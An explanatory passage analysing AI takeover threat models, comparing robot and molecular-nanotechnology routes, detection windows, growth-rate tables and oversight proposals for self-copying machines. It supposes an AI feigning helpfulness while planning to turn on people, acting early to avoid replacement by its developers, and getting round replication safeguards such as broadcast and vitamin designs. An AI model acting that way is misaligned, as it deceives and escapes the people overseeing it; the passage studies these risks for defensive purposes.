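A sudden advantage in production could quickly become a military or political one. The order of arrival therefore matters to people who worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against people's wishes. Forethought notes that many routes to takeover depend on new physical infrastructure under the AI's control. If that infrastructure grows faster, a takeover could happen sooner.

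### Replacing human workers

An AI that got rid of people before it could replace their work would soon lose its electricity and its supply of chips. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, molecular machines would need no human help, multiply within days, and attract little attention until it was too late to resist. They would also end the AI's dependence on a few vulnerable data centres and give it enough computing power to stay ahead of rival AIs.

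Ordinary robots would do worse on every count, but the essay concludes that they could still be enough for a takeover. In its alternative scenario, an AI first takes over one country and builds up a robot industry there. The scenario assumes that nanotechnology doesn't work and that no AI is vastly smarter than people. According to the essay, chip factories would probably be the hardest part, and construction might take about a year, though that figure is a guess.

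That guess fits poorly with the author's view that the robot industry would have to become about as large as the world economy. Even one doubling of a robot economy would probably take between four months and two years. The author may be overestimating the required size, though, since an AI wouldn't need farms, schools or hospitals.

Readers disagreed about the smallest industry that could survive without people. One thought a clever AI could start with a single robot, a roomful of equipment and some solar panels, and salvage everything else. Another replied that the robot would wear out long before it could make a new chip. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, so chips would probably run short first. If 5 percent of the working chips failed each year, about half would still work after 13 years.

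How many robots the surviving chips could control depends on how many chips each robot needs. One reader rejected the view that controlling a robot will always take at least 10,000 top-end processors. At that rate, a million processors could control only 100 robots, compared with a million robots if each needed one processor.

Other readers questioned whether an AI would need to replace people, since it could give them orders instead. One noted that police officers already arrest people because a computer lists a warrant. The essay's author agrees that an AI could rule through human workers. The infrastructure argument therefore applies to an AI that removes humanity, and much less to one that only takes control.

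### What people would notice

A robot economy is hard to miss, because it needs huge factories, mines, power lines and chip plants. Outsiders could count the buildings even if they couldn't count the robots exactly.

The first molecular machine might come from a laboratory that looked much like any other. But in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal thinks people would have "a very good chance" of detecting and stopping a hostile attempt to build such machines if they looked for one. Titotal limits this judgement to present conditions, and it assumes that research is slow and depends on human staff, so it is less reassuring about a superintelligence with an automated laboratory.

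People could watch a robot industry grow without seeing it as a threat, however. One reader of the infrastructure essay thought an AI wouldn't need secrecy, because companies would willingly buy robot-run data centres and help with whatever the robots couldn't yet do. In this scenario, the robot sector would then outgrow the human one and outbid people for land, security and political influence. The reader compared the result to the enclosures in early modern England, when landowners took over common land and pushed out the people who used it.

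If molecular machines came first, there might be fewer warning signs, though there would probably be some if Christiano is right that weaker AIs would already have done something nearly as impressive. Once the machines exist, the time available to respond depends mainly on the industry's doubling time. If people notice a hostile industry when it is a thousandth of the size at which they could no longer stop it, it has ten doublings left. The table also shows how much larger one party's industry would be than that of an otherwise identical rival who started three months later.

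| Doubling time | Time left to respond | Effect of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 1.2 times as large |
| 6 months | 5 years | 1.4 times as large |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 8,000 times as large |
| 1 day | 10 days | leader runs short of sunlit land before the rival starts |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | the same, much sooner |

Ten days is shorter than the Cuban missile crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, as believing that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Governments facing machines that doubled every hour would have less time than that, and would also have to work out what the machines were.

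### Whose help the AI would need

While robots were scarce, an AI would need years of help from landowners, investors, regulators and workers, and any of them could refuse. Their power to refuse would shrink as robots did more of the work. One participant in the infrastructure discussion pointed out that people might eventually depend on robots so heavily that shutting them down would hurt humans almost as much as it would hurt the AI. If robots came first, people would therefore have plenty of time, but their best chance to set limits would come early.

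By the end of that period, it might make little difference which came first. The infrastructure essay lists a world with a robot in every home as one of the few alternatives that could give an AI nearly all the advantages of nanotechnology.

If molecular machines came first, the AI might need help from only the staff of one laboratory, and only until the machines could build whatever it wanted. Some sceptics accept that a dangerous superintelligence could appear soon but expect it to need at least a year of real-world experiments, during which it would rely on people. That year would protect people only if they realised something was wrong, and an AI planning to turn on them would have a strong reason to be helpful in the meantime.

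Waiting is risky for the AI too, because a rival AI might catch up or its developers might replace it. These risks could push it to act before it is ready. Waiting could also lead to a world with several powerful AIs in different countries, which the infrastructure essay describes as a likely result if an AI needs time to build its industry.

### Who would gain power

The order also affects which people or countries could dominate the others. If the number of robots doubles once a year, existing industry is a large advantage, because a country that starts with a tenth of its rival's factories needs a head start of more than three years to draw level. China, where factories install most of the world's new industrial robots, would begin in a strong position.

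A lead in AI could still matter in a robots-first world. Forethought warns that if industry grows fast enough, a nation ahead in both AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. If robots doubled every six months, a two-year lead would make one country's robot industry 16 times as large as that of a rival growing at the same rate.

If molecular machines could double in hours or days, factories would matter much less and the best AI would matter much more. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first AI to get such technology could use a lead of only months to destroy all its competitors, human or AI. The calculation in the table supports the growth part of their argument, provided the machines double that fast.

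A group of people who control a superintelligence might also take over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this "human takeover" and proposes spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, while keeping advanced AI available to many parties. But wider access could also be dangerous if it let more groups develop molecular weapons. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental problem is the power superintelligence would confer and how easily people could then create dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI escapes control.

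### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

Yudkowsky treats nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and thinks it would probably find something better. The supplement reasons the same way about physics. Cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, so the limits of technology must be at least that high. Drexler's calculations in *Nanosystems* set a higher minimum, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is still well below the true limits, because Drexler chose designs that were easy to analyse over designs that would work best.

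Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the method with an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed in 1998, a tank of diamond or sapphire-like crystal a thousandth of a millimetre across. Freitas calculated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres of pressure but designed it to hold only 1,000. Even so, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red blood cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design may not work, but they argue that natural blood cells are probably nowhere near the best possible.

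Even if molecular machines are a lower bound on what physics allows, they are a lower bound on what an AI could build only if it can find a workable design and finish the experiments in time. Yudkowsky and Soares call this their "best guess", and it depends on how many rounds of experiments the AI would need, which nobody knows. If general-purpose molecular machines turned out to be impractical, they wouldn't be a lower bound on either.

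*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on molecular machines less than its critics often assume. In its story, the AI takes over without general-purpose molecular manufacturing. Molecular machines appear in the ending, along with computers the size of stars. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, in the book's online supplement, describes the technologies in that chapter as speculative and says it doesn't matter how close a superintelligence could get to the physical limits.

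### Whether the argument needs nanotechnology

Some people who take AI risk seriously would prefer to leave nanotechnology out of the argument. *For FAI* ("friendly" AI), a 2013 online essay by someone who works on materials, describes superhuman AI as much more plausible than programmable molecular machines. A story that requires both must be less likely than one that requires only the AI. The essay also raises the concern that physicists will dismiss the whole subject when somebody skips over the chemistry, and suggests that an AI could take control through ordinary politics and persuasion anyway.

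Some evidence supports the worry about credibility. titotal searched for "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase from Yudkowsky's 2022 list of dangers, and found no academic uses. The phrase seems to be Yudkowsky's own. Émile Torres, a critic of the movement around AI risk, has called it "patently ridiculous" and used it as a reason to dismiss the danger.

One reply to *For FAI* was that nanotechnology is one of perhaps a dozen inventions that could give an AI a decisive advantage, so at least one will probably work. If each of 12 inventions had an independent 20 percent chance of working, there would be a 93 percent chance that at least one would work. But the chances aren't independent. If experiments slowed down a superintelligence much more than Yudkowsky expects, they would delay most of the 12.

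One commenter on titotal's essay argued that nanotechnology isn't essential to the claim that AI could defeat humanity, but is central to the claim that everyone could die with no warning, because it would let an AI make its own computing hardware without first building a global supply chain. Another replied that Yudkowsky often says his argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology. These views can be compatible because a takeover remains possible without nanotechnology, but it would probably take longer and leave more evidence, which would change what people could do about it.

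### Proposals for oversight

Freitas and Merkle trace safety proposals for self-copying molecular machines back to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. A 1999 workshop in California turned such ideas into guidelines, which the Foresight Institute published the next year (*Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*, 2000). Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) sets out a sixth draft of the guidelines.

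The central recommendation is to avoid autonomous replicators, machines that carry both the equipment and the instructions to copy themselves. Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that molecular manufacturing doesn't need them. A factory can use specialised tools that don't work outside it, much as a light bulb doesn't work outside its socket.

For machines that do copy themselves, Jacobstein describes two main safeguards. In a "broadcast" design, the machines store no instructions and have to receive them from outside in encrypted form. A "vitamin" design deliberately keeps closure below 100 percent by making the machines need a substance that doesn't occur in nature, so any that escaped would soon stop multiplying.

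Both safeguards work well against accidents. They would do much less against an AI that ran the factory, since it could send the instructions, supply the missing substance or design a new machine that needs neither. Jacobstein admits that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most such controls, though the attackers he describes are terrorists and other non-state groups.

He suggests enforcement through certified laboratories, random inspections, compulsory insurance and heavy penalties. His precedent is the US National Institutes of Health's rules for genetic engineering, which many private laboratories followed voluntarily. Martine Rothblatt proposed a stricter system. A treaty would give an international body, IntelRep, exclusive control over self-replication, and member states would prosecute violators.

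Jacobstein doubts that a ban would work. Inspectors can partly control nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, but mature molecular machines could be made largely of carbon, which is everywhere. Even a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the few who ignored it. He suggests that treaties may become easier to verify when the inspectors have better technology than the people they inspect. Inspectors dealing with a superintelligence would be at a disadvantage unless they had an equally capable AI they could trust.

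Oversight would therefore have to start before the first self-copying machine exists. The infrastructure essay suggests watching laboratories that make DNA to order, which matter for the protein route, and developing ways to detect molecular machines. Governments could also extend Jacobstein's certification and inspections to automated laboratories under AI control. Inspectors would have an easier job if robots came first, because they could monitor chip supplies, power stations and factories while people still ran most of them.
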